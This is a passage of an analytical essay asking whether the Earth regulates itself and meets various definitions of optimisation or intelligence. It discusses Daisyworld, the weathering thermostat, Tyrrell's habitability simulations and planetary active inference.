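Suppose an unstable arrangement lasts 10 million years on average, a stable one lasts a billion, and each reset has a one in ten chance of producing a stable one. On average, nine unstable arrangements, lasting 90 million years in total, come before each stable one. Over a very long period, the planet spends about 92% of its time in stable arrangements, even though 90% of the arrangements that arise are unstable and no planets compete or reproduce.

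This answers Dawkins's demand for a population of planets, but the process is much weaker than ordinary natural selection. In the example, the tenth arrangement is no more likely to be stable than the first, whereas selection on organisms builds each improvement on earlier ones. Survivors might carry useful genes from one arrangement to the next, which would let some improvements accumulate. The process also works only if some life survives every collapse.

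Arthur and Wilkinson are sympathetic to Gaia but think Doolittle's project is unnecessary. They argue that a theory of the planet has to be consistent with natural selection, as it does with chemistry, but natural selection doesn't have to explain it. They also complain that he says little about the environment and ignores decades of modelling. Doolittle dismisses the regulation in Daisyworld, the best-known model, as "baked in", but they cite a different model from 2007, in which simulated microbes in a flask reproduce and mutate under simple rules. The microbes came to recycle nutrients for one another without being programmed to. This shows that evolving organisms can produce such a system, which Dawkins had doubted, though a model can't establish that the Earth works the same way.

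### Whether survival is evidence of anything

Anyone who looks at their own planet's past will find that it stayed habitable long enough for them to evolve, however unlikely that was. If the Earth had become uninhabitable a billion years ago, we wouldn't be here to discuss its history. This observer selection effect could undermine any argument based on how long life has lasted on Earth.

Arthur and Wilkinson accept much of the criticism. They write that selection by survival, in its plainest form, is almost a tautology, because it means only that things that survive have properties that let them survive. Applied to Gaia, it is little more than the anthropic principle, that the planet must be suitable for us because otherwise we wouldn't exist. They think this version is still useful as a null model, the result to expect if nothing more interesting is happening. They think persistence explains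 more when the persisting thing also changes over time, or when one system goes through repeated trials. The resulting version of Gaia is more limited than Lovelock's.

If life begins on 1,000 planets that do not regulate themselves, and each has a 1% chance of staying habitable for four billion years, about 10 will do so. If 100 of the planets instead have stabilising feedbacks that raise their chance to 50%, and the other 900 still have a 1% chance, about 59 will stay habitable, and about 50 of those will have the feedbacks.

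Observers in both scenarios look back on four billion habitable years, so they can't work out which scenario they are in from the length of that history. Doolittle and Lovelock therefore could not settle their disagreement just by pointing out that we are here. But if other evidence shows that some planets have stabilising feedbacks, observers should put the probability that their own planet is one of them at 50 in 59.

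A survey of distant planets would also find long-lived life about six times as often in the second scenario as in the first. A planet with stabilising feedbacks tends to recover from the next large disturbance, while one that has only been lucky has no particular tendency to do so. Evidence about how those feedbacks work is therefore more informative than the fact that life has survived.

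## Whether the Earth regulates itself, and towards what state

The Earth could have stabilising feedbacks without ever having competed against other planets. Whether it does is a question about rocks, air and climate, and the answer depends on which version of the Gaia hypothesis we test. Its supporters have reworded it several times since the 1970s.

### From ideal conditions to tolerable ones

In an early and very strong version of the hypothesis, *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere* (Lovelock and Margulis, 1974) claimed that conditions over most of the Earth's surface had "never varied from those most favourable for life" in 3.2 billion years. Lovelock and Margulis wrote that liquid water had always been present and the pH (a measure of acidity) had never been far from neutral, although they estimated that the sun's output had risen by at least 30%. A companion paper, *Homeostatic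 Tendencies of the Earth's Atmosphere*, described chance as an unlikely explanation and proposed that living things use energy to keep these conditions optimal.

Lovelock later weakened the claim, describing the regulated state as only "tolerable for the biota", or living things in general (Lovelock, 1989). *The Gaia Hypothesis* (Kirchner, 2003) quotes a 1995 passage in which Lovelock called the original statement wrong and said that regulation emerges from living things and their surroundings together. Arthur and Wilkinson likewise claim only that planet-wide behaviours such as temperature regulation are "generally beneficial for life".

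It is much easier for a planet to stay tolerable for life than to stay ideal for it. Kirchner points out that, between them, organisms can live across a temperature range of more than 60 °C and a hundredfold range of oxygen levels. Conditions on a planet could change a great deal within those limits without making it uninhabitable.

In *The Gaia hypothesis*, the Earth scientist James Kirchner (1989) arranged the claims that go by the name of Gaia from the self-evident to the highly speculative. The weaker claims are "influential Gaia", that life affects the air, water and rock, and "coevolutionary Gaia", which adds that life and its surroundings change each other. Hardly anyone disputes either. The stronger claims are "homeostatic Gaia", that biological feedbacks stabilise the environment, and "optimising Gaia", that life makes the environment more suitable for itself.

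Kirchner argues that the homeostatic and optimising claims conflict. If a plant grows better in warmth and also warms its surroundings, more plants produce more warmth, which produces more plants. This is positive feedback, so organisms that improve their own conditions should destabilise them.

### Daisyworld

The best-known reply to Gaia's critics is a model of an imaginary planet where only daisies grow. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, gave it black daisies, white daisies and a sun that slowly brightens. The model has five parts:

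- **Energy balance.** The planet settles at the temperature T at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs: σ(T + 273)<sup>4</sup> = SL(1 − A). Here σ is a physical constant, S is 917 watts per square metre, L is the sun's brightness (1 is the standard value) and A is the fraction of light that the planet reflects.
- **Reflectivity.** White daisies reflect 75% of the light, bare ground 50% and black daisies 25%. A is the average over the whole surface.
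- **Local temperature.** A patch that reflects a fraction A<sub>i</sub> has the temperature T<sub>i</sub> = T + 20(A − A<sub>i</sub>). Black patches are therefore always 10 °C warmer than white ones.
- **Growth.** Daisies grow at a rate β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>. They grow fastest at 22.5 °C and stop growing at 5 °C and 40 °C.
- **Death.** If x is the fraction of the planet that is bare, each colour's area grows at a rate of xβ − 0.3 per unit of area, where 0.3 is the death rate.

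If both colours survive and their areas have stopped changing, xβ must equal 0.3 for each of them, so both must grow at the same rate. But black daisies are 10 °C warmer than white ones, and the growth curve is symmetrical around 22.5 °C. They can therefore grow equally fast only if the white daisies are at 17.5 °C and the black ones at 27.5 °C.

The sun's brightness doesn't appear anywhere in that argument. At those two temperatures β is about 0.92, so bare ground covers 0.3/0.92, or about 33% of the planet, and daisies cover the other 67%. A brighter sun changes only the mix of colours:

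| Sun's brightness | Black daisies | White daisies | Planet's temperature | Temperature without daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% | 12% | 24.6 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 1.0 | 27% | 40% | 21.8 °C | 26.9 °C |
| 1.3 | 3% | 64% | 19.5 °C | 47.2 °C |

The planet as a whole cools as the sun brightens, because a growing share of it is at the white daisies' cooler temperature. Watson and Lovelock point out that the model has no built-in target temperature, but the daisies still return to the same two temperatures after a disturbance.

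This works only over a limited range of brightness. With these numbers, both colours survive from about 0.74 to 1.36. White daisies then continue alone until about 1.56, when they suddenly die out and the planet's temperature jumps from roughly 31 °C to 62 °C. They can't grow back until the brightness falls to about 1.22, because without them the ground is too hot for new daisies to grow. Daisies of the same shade as the ground, which can't affect the temperature, would survive over a narrower range, from about 0.77 to 1.14.

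In Daisyworld, neither black nor white daisies live at the temperature at which they grow best. The black daisies warm themselves and are too hot, while the white daisies cool themselves and are too cold. If black daisies spread, they become even hotter and grow more slowly. The feedback is negative because their effect on the temperature is bad for them, which is how the model avoids Kirchner's objection. Daisyworld is an example of homeostatic Gaia, but it does not support the idea that life keeps conditions at their best for itself.

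### What the model takes for granted

Doolittle's complaint that the regulation is "baked in" is partly right. In the basic model, whatever helps a daisy when the planet is too cold also warms the planet. Watson and Lovelock tested what happens without this match by adding white clouds that form only above black daisies. Black daisies were still warmer than white ones, but now they cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, and the black ones kept stabilising the temperature alone.

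Watson and Lovelock concluded that the regulation comes from the shape of the growth curve, since growth slows if the planet gets too hot or too cold. That makes the result less dependent on the daisies' colours, but it requires a fixed preferred temperature. If daisies could quickly evolve to prefer whatever temperature they experienced, the planet's temperature could drift and they would keep growing just as well.

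In variants of the model that include evolution, Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that random mutation and natural selection can produce temperature regulation and extend its range. They also found that life can survive a wider range of conditions if organisms adapt to their environment or tolerate extremes. But the survival of tolerant organisms is not evidence that anything is regulating the temperature. Likewise, a long fossil record could mean either that the temperature was regulated or that organisms adapted to or tolerated changes in it.

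Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) write in *Daisyworld* that the purpose of the Daisyworld model is to show that a planet can regulate itself without foresight or planning by its organisms, and the model does show this. But Watson and Lovelock, who created the model, called it "rather tenuous" to extend their conclusions to the Earth, where organisms have conflicting needs and affect much more than temperature.

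### A thermostat made of rock

The leading explanation for the Earth's long-term climate doesn't need daisies, or perhaps any life at all. Walker, Hays and Kasting (1981), in *A Negative Feedback Mechanism for the Long-Term Stabilization of Earth's Surface Temperature*, proposed that the weathering of silicate rock controls the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. It works as follows:

1. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, a greenhouse gas.
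2. Some of it dissolves in rainwater and forms a weak acid, which slowly dissolves silicate minerals.
3. Rivers carry the dissolved material to the sea, where it ends up in carbonate minerals such as those in limestone. This removes the carbon from the air.
4. Warmth speeds up the weathering, so a hotter planet loses carbon dioxide faster and cools down. On a colder planet weathering slows, and volcanic carbon dioxide builds up until the planet warms.

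Suppose weathering removes 10% more carbon dioxide for each degree of warming and depends on nothing else. Only one temperature makes removal equal to the amount volcanoes emit. If the sun brightens, carbon dioxide falls until the planet returns to that temperature. If volcanoes double their emissions, the planet has to warm by about 7.3 °C before removal matches emissions again. The target temperature therefore depends on geology and has no built-in connection with what organisms need.

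Real weathering also slows when rain contains less carbon dioxide, which makes the correction incomplete. If halving the carbon dioxide cools the planet by 3 °C and also slows weathering by 19% at any given temperature, then a brighter sun that would otherwise have warmed the planet by 10 °C warms it by about 4.2 °C, and carbon dioxide falls to roughly a quarter of its old level. Walker and colleagues likewise claimed only that their mechanism could partially stabilise the temperature against a brightening sun, and they called its quantitative details speculative.

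Kasting (2019) expects a similar feedback on rocky planets around other stars if they resemble the Earth in certain ways, most importantly by having enough water but not too much. Life is not among the conditions he stresses most.

Life can still change the temperature at which the planet settles, even if it doesn't supply the feedback. Plant roots and soil microbes help to break down rock. In the simple example, if they doubled the rate of weathering at every temperature, the planet would settle 7.3 °C cooler. If the sun then brightened, carbon dioxide would fall until the planet returned to that lower temperature, through the same feedback that would operate on a lifeless planet.

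Watson and Lovelock suggested how life might regulate the Earth's temperature. If the Earth cooled, barren polar regions would spread and biological activity would decline. Living things would then remove less carbon dioxide, and the planet would warm again. To credit life with this regulation, we would have to know how much of the response to temperature is biological and how much would happen with rock and water alone.

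The weathering thermostat also has problems. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, cites field studies suggesting that weathering depends strongly on the supply of fresh rock as well as on climate. He adds that weathering doesn't seem to have slowed as the Earth cooled over the Cenozoic, the last 66 million years. But a steady rate during cooling is compatible with the thermostat. If new mountains exposed more fresh rock while volcanic output stayed the same, the planet would cool until weathering returned to its old rate.

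His other example, the intense warming of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum about 56 million years ago, may be more telling. Some researchers attribute the Earth's recovery to the burial of organic carbon, which comes from living things, rather than to silicate weathering. If they are right, the evidence against the rock thermostat is also evidence that life helped the climate to recover.

### Billions of years of liquid water

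The strongest evidence for some kind of regulation is that the Earth seems to have had liquid water somewhere on its surface for three or four billion years. The sun now heats the planet about 30% more intensely than it did early on. If nothing else had changed, either the early Earth would have been frozen or today's oceans would be boiling. Tyrrell reports that scientists have plausible explanations for why neither happened, but no firm consensus.

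About every 100,000 years, geological processes add and remove as much carbon as the air, oceans, soils and living things hold in total. If removal exceeded supply by 25%, the oceans would freeze within a few million years. If supply exceeded removal by 25%, they would boil away within a few tens of millions of years. It's hard to see how supply and removal could have stayed so closely matched for billions of years without any negative feedback.

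Venus and Mars show that planets don't always stay habitable. The average surface temperature is above 460 °C on Venus and below −50 °C on Mars, although Mars seems to have had liquid water once.

But the Earth's climate record is much less smooth than Lovelock and Margulis claimed in 1974. In a later paper on the Precambrian climate, Walker described widespread glacial deposits from about 2.3 billion years ago and from 800 to 600 million years ago, but found no clear signs of continental glaciation in the billion years between. Kasting writes that liquid water persisted except "perhaps" during some of the Snowball Earth episodes, when ice covered most or all of the planet. Weathering slows in the cold, so volcanic carbon dioxide accumulates and could end such an episode. This doesn't prevent the freeze, because ice reflects sunlight and can cool the planet long before the carbon dioxide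 has built up.

Life may have caused some of these freezes. Tyrrell attributes extreme glaciations to the first organisms that produced oxygen by photosynthesis and, much later, to the spread of the first forests. He also notes that some algae survived near the surface through the later Snowball episodes, so at least a few places must have stayed habitable.

Oxygen is an even clearer case of life disrupting its own environment. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which poisoned the anaerobic bacteria that had been the dominant form of life. Kirchner writes that they died out wherever they were exposed to the air, and now survive only in refuges such as sediments and our guts. Animals like us later benefited from the change. Anyone who claims that Gaia's effects are "generally beneficial for life" therefore has to specify which organisms benefit and when.

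The largest mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, killed most marine species, and another, 66 million years ago, killed all the dinosaurs except birds. Some life survived both, so they don't refute the claim that the planet stays tolerable for some form of life, but they do count against the idea that it stays comfortable for whatever is living on it at the time.

### Tyrrell's 100,000 planets

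Toby Tyrrell, an ocean scientist at the University of Southampton, reviewed much of this evidence in his 2013 book *On Gaia*. He concluded that the Gaia hypothesis was wrong overall, though parts of it were right. He argued, among other things, that if organisms affect the climate only as a by-product of looking after themselves, their effects can be either stabilising or destructive. He also raised the possibility that the Earth had stayed habitable by luck. In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, he recalls being "shot down" for suggesting this at a meeting of mostly Earth scientists.

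He tried to show with a 2020 simulation that luck mattered. Each simulated planet has a single variable, its surface temperature, and fails if this leaves the range from −10 °C to 60 °C. The program picks 2 to 20 evenly spaced temperatures in this range and gives each a random rate of warming or cooling. If a planet happens to warm just below some temperature and cool just above it, that temperature is an attractor. Each planet also has a random long-term trend, which represents changes such as a brightening star.

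Random shocks then push the temperature up or down, as an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might. Over three billion years, a planet undergoes on average about 12,000 shocks of around 2 °C, 220 of around 8 °C and two or three of around 32 °C.

Tyrrell first tried a few planets in a milder version with no long-term trend. A planet with no feedbacks failed in all 1,000 runs, while one he had designed to return quickly to the middle of the range survived all 1,000.

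He then simulated 100,000 randomly generated planets 100 times each, changing the shocks and starting temperature between runs but keeping each planet's feedbacks the same. Only one planet survived for three billion years in every run, and 8,710 did so at least once. According to the University of Southampton (2020), about 8,000 of these 8,710 planets survived in fewer than 50 of their 100 runs, and about 4,500 in fewer than 10.

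The Earth has had only one run, so it is most usefully compared with planets that survived their first. On average, these planets had a 39% chance of surviving a second run. The success rate over all ten million runs was about 1.45%, so a planet that had survived once was about 27 times as likely to survive another run as a planet picked at random. Surviving once was strong evidence that a planet had good feedbacks, but it would still fail more often than not if its history were repeated with different shocks.

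In 2025 Meynell and Lopez accepted that the Earth's stability could be luck, but objected that settling for this answer too readily means giving up on scientific explanation. The simulation suggests a way to include chance in a scientific explanation, since it tests how much survival depends on a planet's properties and how much on what happens to it.

The 39% depends on how strong feedbacks are on a typical planet, which Tyrrell had to guess, so it isn't an estimate of the Earth's chances. Success rates varied greatly across the 37 alternative versions of the model he tried, but both feedbacks and chance mattered in all of them. The model also combines all of a planet's feedbacks into one rate of warming or cooling, so it can't show whether those feedbacks come from life or rock.

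The Earth's feedbacks could be regulating it even if it acquired them by luck. Supporters of Gaia call this "lucky Gaia", and use "probable Gaia" for the claim that life makes such feedbacks likely on any planet where it is abundant.

### How tightly, and over what timescale

Feedbacks that work over millions of years may have little effect over centuries. When Kirchner wrote in 2003, humans had raised carbon dioxide in the air by about 35%. Life on land takes up and releases roughly 120 billion tonnes of carbon a year, but its net uptake had increased by only 2 or 3 billion tonnes in response, or about 2% of that flow. The ocean's uptake had also risen by about 2%. Kirchner calculated that changes of 3–4% in these flows could have prevented the whole rise in carbon dioxide.

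He also cites a 1989 estimate that biological feedbacks would amplify global warming, with a combined gain between 0.08 and 0.44. A gain of g multiplies an initial warming by 1/(1 − g), so these feedbacks alone would turn 1 °C of warming into 1.09 to 1.79 °C. The estimate is old and its range is wide, but the whole range is positive, whereas homeostatic Gaia predicts a negative gain.

The Vostok ice core from Antarctica also indicates that, over the ice ages of the last 400,000 years, carbon dioxide, methane and dimethyl sulphide (a gas that plankton produce) made warm periods warmer and cold periods colder. Kirchner says that calling this regulation is like saying a drunk driver regulates his truck by bouncing off parked cars on both sides of the street.

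He goes further and argues that any biological thermostat based on carbon dioxide has been connected backwards for at least 300 million years, because high temperatures coincided with high carbon dioxide. This doesn't follow, because if volcanoes release more carbon dioxide, temperature and carbon dioxide will both rise even when weathering counteracts the increase. We would expect them to move in opposite directions only if the original disturbance came from something else, such as the sun.

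Defenders of the Gaia hypothesis reply that it is about billions of years, and that the last million may be unrepresentative. Kirchner answers that we know recent history best, and that older rocks can average out rapid changes. Both points are fair. The recent evidence is enough to reject tight biological control of the air over centuries or ice ages, but it is a much weaker test of weathering, which would need on the order of 100,000 years or more to correct a large change in carbon dioxide.

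Surface temperature is the best candidate for something the Earth regulates, though only loosely. Over hundreds of millions of years, it has stayed within the range that allows liquid water somewhere on the planet, with large swings and a few near-global freezes. The case that the Earth regulates the composition of its air is much weaker, because oxygen levels have risen enormously and carbon dioxide levels have to vary for weathering to control the temperature.

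Scientists do not yet know how much life contributes to this regulation. Arthur and Wilkinson observe that much of what Lovelock wanted to study is now called Earth system science, and that Gaia differs mainly in the importance it gives to life. A planet with the same volcanoes, oceans and rocks but no life might also have stayed warm and wet for billions of years, though at a different temperature.

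## Whether the Earth meets each definition

Several researchers think the Earth's feedbacks amount to more than regulation. They describe the planet as a simple kind of agent, or as something that could become intelligent. Their work is the best case that the Earth meets some of the definitions, although they don't claim it is superintelligent.

### Planetary intelligence

In *Planetary Intelligence* (2022), the astrobiologist Sara Walker describes planetary intelligence, an idea she developed with Adam Frank and David Grinspoon. They define it as knowledge that a planet's inhabitants gain and use collectively, on a global scale, and that becomes part of how the planet's air, water, rock and life work together. They doubt that a benevolent dictator who ran the whole Earth well would count, because the control would still be local.

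They propose five properties that such a planet should have:

- **Emergence.** The planet as a whole does things that nobody could predict from its parts alone.
- **Networks.** Physical, chemical and biological processes affect one another across the globe.
- **Meaningful information.** Some changes act as signals to the system that receives them.
- **Complex adaptation.** Many partly independent agents produce large-scale patterns, which then influence the agents.
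- **Autopoiesis, or self-production.** The system keeps making the things it needs in order to continue.

A lifeless planet could have as much oxygen as an inhabited one, but Frank, Grinspoon and Walker argue that only a biosphere can treat a change in oxygen as a signal, meaning information it can respond to. Responding to a change can't be the whole difference, because silicate rock also responds to warmth by weathering faster. They add that information means something to a system that has to maintain itself. A sugar gradient matters to a bacterium, for example, because the bacterium needs food to survive. That seems right for bacteria, but it doesn't show that the biosphere as a whole responds to signals, since each organism could be responding only for itself.

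"Intelligence as a planetary scale process" divides a planet's history into four stages. In an immature biosphere, life has little effect on the planet. In a mature biosphere, life strongly affects the air and oceans, and may help to stabilise them. An immature technosphere is an industrial civilisation that changes the planet unintentionally, and a mature technosphere is one that deliberately sustains both itself and the biosphere.

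They think the Earth doesn't yet fully meet their definition of planetary intelligence, and they place it in the third stage. In their rough diagram, it now has less planetary intelligence than it had before industry, because industry is damaging the conditions on which civilisation depends. Walker writes that "we haven't yet reached this scale of global intelligence". Their closest example is the international effort to stop destroying the ozone layer, but they call even that "nascent" because separate governments and individuals made the decisions.

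### A biosphere that infers

A more mathematical case comes from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston first developed as a theory of the brain. Under this principle, a system that persists can be described as if it were predicting its surroundings and acting to make its predictions come true. Applying the principle requires a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of the system from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives you no further information about the outside.

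Rubin, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Future climates*, applied this to the Gaia hypothesis. They treated the biosphere's metabolism as the inside, the sunlight reaching the surface as the outside, and changes in greenhouse gases and reflectivity as the planet's actions. Rubin, Da Costa and Friston (2021), in *Earth system resilience through planetary active inference*, described the result as a form of resilience, a more modest claim than calling it intelligence.

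Rubin, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale*, then built a simulation with four variables. The amount of living matter is the inside, absorbed sunlight is the outside, carbon dioxide is the action and surface temperature is the sensory input. They ran it 100 times for 200,000 simulated years and discarded the first half of each run. Their estimates of absorbed sunlight, made from the amount of living matter alone, had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values. When they stopped living matter from affecting the carbon cycle, the correlation fell to about 0.001.

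The comparison shows that life's effect on carbon matters in the model, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that the biosphere has beliefs. Rubin and colleagues use "belief" in a technical sense, for a probability distribution that the amount of living matter encodes. The height of the mercury in a thermometer also carries information about the weather, but that doesn't show that the thermometer has beliefs in the ordinary sense. Rubin and colleagues call their model exploratory and acknowledge that it leaves out clouds and ocean circulation. When they gave high and low latitudes separate temperatures, life and sunlight, the correlations dropped to 0.41 and 0.15 in the most balanced version.

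They also heated the simulated surface suddenly to 47 °C. It returned to its usual temperature in about 750 years, while carbon dioxide took more than 2,500 years to recover. A lifeless planet would also cool after sudden heating, because a hotter surface radiates more heat, so the recovery alone is weak evidence of agency.

A more general worry is that the free energy principle applies too easily. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* reports that it describes any system stable enough to be identified over time. *Resurrecting Gaia* argues that the Earth meets the requirements, which is probably true but not very informative if a rock meets them too. Some philosophers also complain that researchers confuse two kinds of Markov blanket: a statistical tool for deciding which variables to consider, and a physical boundary like a cell membrane. Finding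 the statistical kind in a model of the Earth doesn't show that the planet has the physical kind.

### Comparing the Earth with people

The Earth system includes humans, so it contains the best chess players, physicists and poets. That doesn't make the Earth itself better than nearly everyone at chess, physics and poetry, just as a lift isn't good at chess because a grandmaster is inside it. To attribute a result to the planet, we need a reason to think that the planet produced it, and not just one of its inhabitants.

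Without people, the Earth falls far short of this definition, because little that its other organisms do resembles scientific creativity or social skills. They do things that no engineer can match, such as building bodies out of air, water and sunlight, and recycling nutrients across whole continents. These abilities are the strongest argument for the Earth, but most of them are chemistry rather than cognition.

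The Earth has a stronger claim to superintelligence if people are counted as part of it, because humanity together outperforms any single person in most fields. But this makes the Earth superintelligent only if humanity counts as a single intellect. Even then, the oceans and rocks would contribute very little to that performance, so it would be odd to call the whole planet superintelligent.

A system passes the efficiency test if humans can't predict its mistakes. A system can be hard to predict and still make predictable errors, so the best argument for the Earth, that we often can't predict its climate in detail, doesn't show that it passes. Even if we accept living matter as the planet's estimate of sunlight, the correlation of 0.88 in the model by Rubin and colleagues leaves about 22% of the variation unexplained. Someone with a satellite could measure sunlight directly and tell when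 the estimate was too high.

To test the planet's strategy, we also have to give it a goal. If the goal is to stay habitable, the planet isn't efficient, because people can easily think of improvements, such as preventing newly evolved organisms from triggering a near-global freeze. If it has no goal, it isn't efficient either, because its actions can't be good or bad strategy.

### How many bits a temperate climate is worth

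Measuring optimisation power does not require comparing the Earth with people. Rubin and colleagues cite geological evidence that the Earth's surface has stayed between 0 and 40 °C for about four billion years. The Snowball Earth episodes make that range doubtful, but the calculation below uses it for convenience and assumes that any temperature inside it ranks above any temperature outside it. The figures are only illustrative, because the baselines are invented.

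Under one baseline, a planet's temperature is equally likely to be anything from −50 °C, roughly as on Mars, to 460 °C, roughly as on Venus. The range from 0 to 40 °C covers 40 of those 510 degrees, so its default probability is about 0.078, and being in it counts as 3.67 bits of optimisation. The other baseline is a lifeless Earth on which rock still weathers. If such a planet had a 90% chance of being in the range, the same outcome would count as only 0.15 bits.

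| Baseline | Chance of 0–40 °C | Bits for one period | Bits for 40 independent periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from Mars to Venus | 0.078 | 3.67 | 147 |
| Lifeless Earth with weathering | 0.9 | 0.15 | 6.1 |

For the last column, we divide four billion years into 40 periods of 100 million years and draw a new temperature for each. This inflates the Earth's score, because a planet that is temperate in one period is more likely to be temperate in the next. If a planet kept its original temperature, its whole history would score no more than one period. If we instead made 400 independent draws, the totals would be ten times as large. The same history can therefore score anywhere from 0.15 bits to well over 1,000.

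The choice of baseline depends partly on what we think is doing the optimising. If it is life, the baseline should be the Earth with its rocks but without life, as in the second row. If it is the Earth as a whole, removing it would leave no planet to have a temperature, so other planets might be a rough substitute. Using the first row to show how much life has achieved would attribute the effects of the rocks to life.

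The Earth has plausibly done at least some optimisation, since a temperate climate seems less likely without the Earth's feedbacks. But nobody yet knows how many bits of optimisation this amounts to, so the claim that the Earth is a *powerful* optimiser remains unproven on this definition.

### Who ranks the planet's states

The calculation also assumed that 20 °C is better than −50 °C. That is our preference, but Yudkowsky's measure requires the optimiser's own preference ordering, or at least one that helps us predict what the optimiser will do.

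The free energy principle supplies a kind of ordering, because it treats the states in which a system usually stays as the ones it acts to maintain. This comes close to saying that the planet prefers whatever it does. If the Earth had frozen permanently, it would count as preferring to be frozen. *Resurrecting Gaia* goes further and describes human behaviour that upsets the planet's balance as "maladaptive or pathological". By that standard, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen were also pathological, although there would be no animals without them. The judgement seems to reflect a human preference for the present climate rather than the mathematics.

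Combining the interests of all organisms wouldn't necessarily give us a ranking either. Suppose there are three equally large groups of organisms and three possible states of the planet, A, B and C:

- One group does best in A, next best in B and worst in C.
- Another does best in B, next best in C and worst in A.
- The remaining group does best in C, next best in A and worst in B.

Two groups out of three do better in A than in B, two in B than in C, and two in C than in A. Majority preference is therefore circular and can't serve as the ordering. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker cite his theorem as a warning that what favours a collective may not be what its members prefer. They also ask for whom a planet should be sustainable,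 and accept that this is partly a moral question.

We could rank states only by whether any life survives. This ordering is simple and doesn't favour humans, but it ranks a planet covered in bacterial slime equal to one covered in rainforests and cities. Choosing it also makes the test much easier to pass.

### Whether the Earth returns to a target

The Earth fits Flint's definition best, because that definition requires a target set but not a complete ranking. *The ground of optimization* assumes that life on Earth is an optimising system. Flint describes an existential catastrophe as this system leaving its basin of attraction.

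He doesn't say what its target set is, and his remark depends on it. If the target is any surviving life, an asteroid that killed every human wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, because some microbes would survive. If the target is a planet with a human civilisation, the basin is much smaller and an asteroid could easily push us out of it. People who worry about existential catastrophes usually care about the future of humanity, so the smaller basin is the one that matters to them, and evidence that life in general is hard to destroy isn't very reassuring.

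For surface temperature, the long record of liquid water and the weathering feedback count in the Earth's favour, while the near-global freezes and the possible role of luck count against it. Overall, the Earth seems to meet the definition, but only loosely and over very long periods. This result puts the Earth in the same class as the ball in a valley, so it doesn't tell us whether the planet is intelligent.

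The Earth may also be retargetable to some degree, and Flint thinks retargetability might be close to what people mean by agency. Microscopic changes inside cells led to photosynthesis that produces oxygen, which eventually gave the planet a very different atmosphere. But nobody chose this new target, and it isn't clear that the Earth regulated itself as well afterwards, whereas a robot given a new goal stays as capable as before.

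### Predators, prey and balance

One comment on Flint's essay tries to fit natural selection into his definition. The possible states are all the arrangements of matter on a planet. The basin is every arrangement that includes living things, and the target set is every arrangement in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly constant. For example, if a predator becomes so good at hunting that it eats all its prey, it starves, and the remaining animals are in balance again.

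The comment sensibly concludes that many stable balances are possible. It is therefore misleading to say that selection was optimising for intelligence just because the Earth ended up with humans. Humans might even turn out to be a predator that harms itself by being too successful.

However, predators and prey don't always settle into a balance. In a version of the standard Lotka–Volterra model, x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, both measured relative to their balanced levels:

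dx/dt = x(1 − y) and dy/dt = y(x − 1)

If the predator and prey numbers both start at 1, they stay there. If they start anywhere else above zero, they keep repeating one cycle, set by where they started. Adding a few prey moves them permanently to a different cycle, just as a push moves an ideal satellite to a different orbit. Neither the populations nor the satellite has a target in Flint's sense.

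Now suppose that prey also compete for food, so that their numbers follow dx/dt = x(1.2 − 0.2x − y). Both populations still balance at 1, but small swings now shrink by almost half in each cycle, so the populations return to that balance. Whether a predator and its prey form an optimising system therefore depends on details such as competition for food, and not on natural selection, because the animals in these equations never evolve.

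The target set in the comment is also very broad. The planet would reach it even if every species died out except one microbe whose numbers stayed constant. The attempt shows that an ecosystem can fit Flint's definition, but only with a target that barely narrows down what the ecosystem will look like.

### Search and adaptation

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to search internally for options that score well. Natural selection is the best candidate for such a search on a planet without people, but it doesn't compare possible climates and choose one for the planet.

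*The Markov blankets of life* contrasts coupled pendulums with organisms. Each pendulum's motion is determined by its present state and the one just before it, while an organism can consider several options and choose the one with the best expected result. The simulated planet in *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale* is more like the pendulums. Apart from random fluctuations, its present state determines how its carbon dioxide level will change, and no part of it considers alternatives.

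The case is stronger if we count people as part of the Earth. Walker cites the philosopher Benjamin Bratton's suggestion that our awareness of climate change is an example of the Earth modelling its own possible futures. Climate scientists do compare possible futures, but we again need a reason to credit the planet and not just the scientists. Walker's example of an ant colony shows what kind of reason would help. No ant visits every possible nest site, but the colony combines what many ants have found and chooses between the sites. People are now quite good at combining what they know about the climate, but much worse at making a choice that everyone then carries out.

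Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If carbon dioxide cooled the planet instead of warming it, rocks would still weather faster on a warm planet and remove carbon dioxide from the air, but this would now make the planet warmer. The weathering would not change to correct the warming.

Life might do better at adapting. Daisyworld still regulated its temperature when its black daisies cooled the planet instead of warming it. This resembles adaptation only a little, because the daisies were just growing or dying according to their local temperatures, and a different change might have ended the regulation. We can't assume that real organisms would restore the Earth's climate. People could adapt on purpose. If governments learned that carbon dioxide cooled the planet, they would presumably reconsider their efforts to cut it.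 That would make those governments agents without yet making the Earth an agent.

| Definition | Earth without people | Earth with people | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-relative performance | Fails | Passes only if humanity is one intellect | Containing clever people isn't the same as being clever |
| Efficiency | Fails | Fails | We can see better strategies for any goal we give it |
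| Optimisation power | Probably some, amount unknown | Probably some, amount unknown | The baseline can change the score enormously |
| Robust movement to a target | Passes loosely for temperature | Passes loosely over the same long periods | A ball in a valley passes too |
| Internal search | Fails | Some people and institutions pass | Nothing chooses for the whole planet |
| Adaptation to changed effects | Weathering fails; life's response is uncertain | Some people and institutions pass | Restoring the climate would have to be more than a side effect |

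### A planet that would pass more tests

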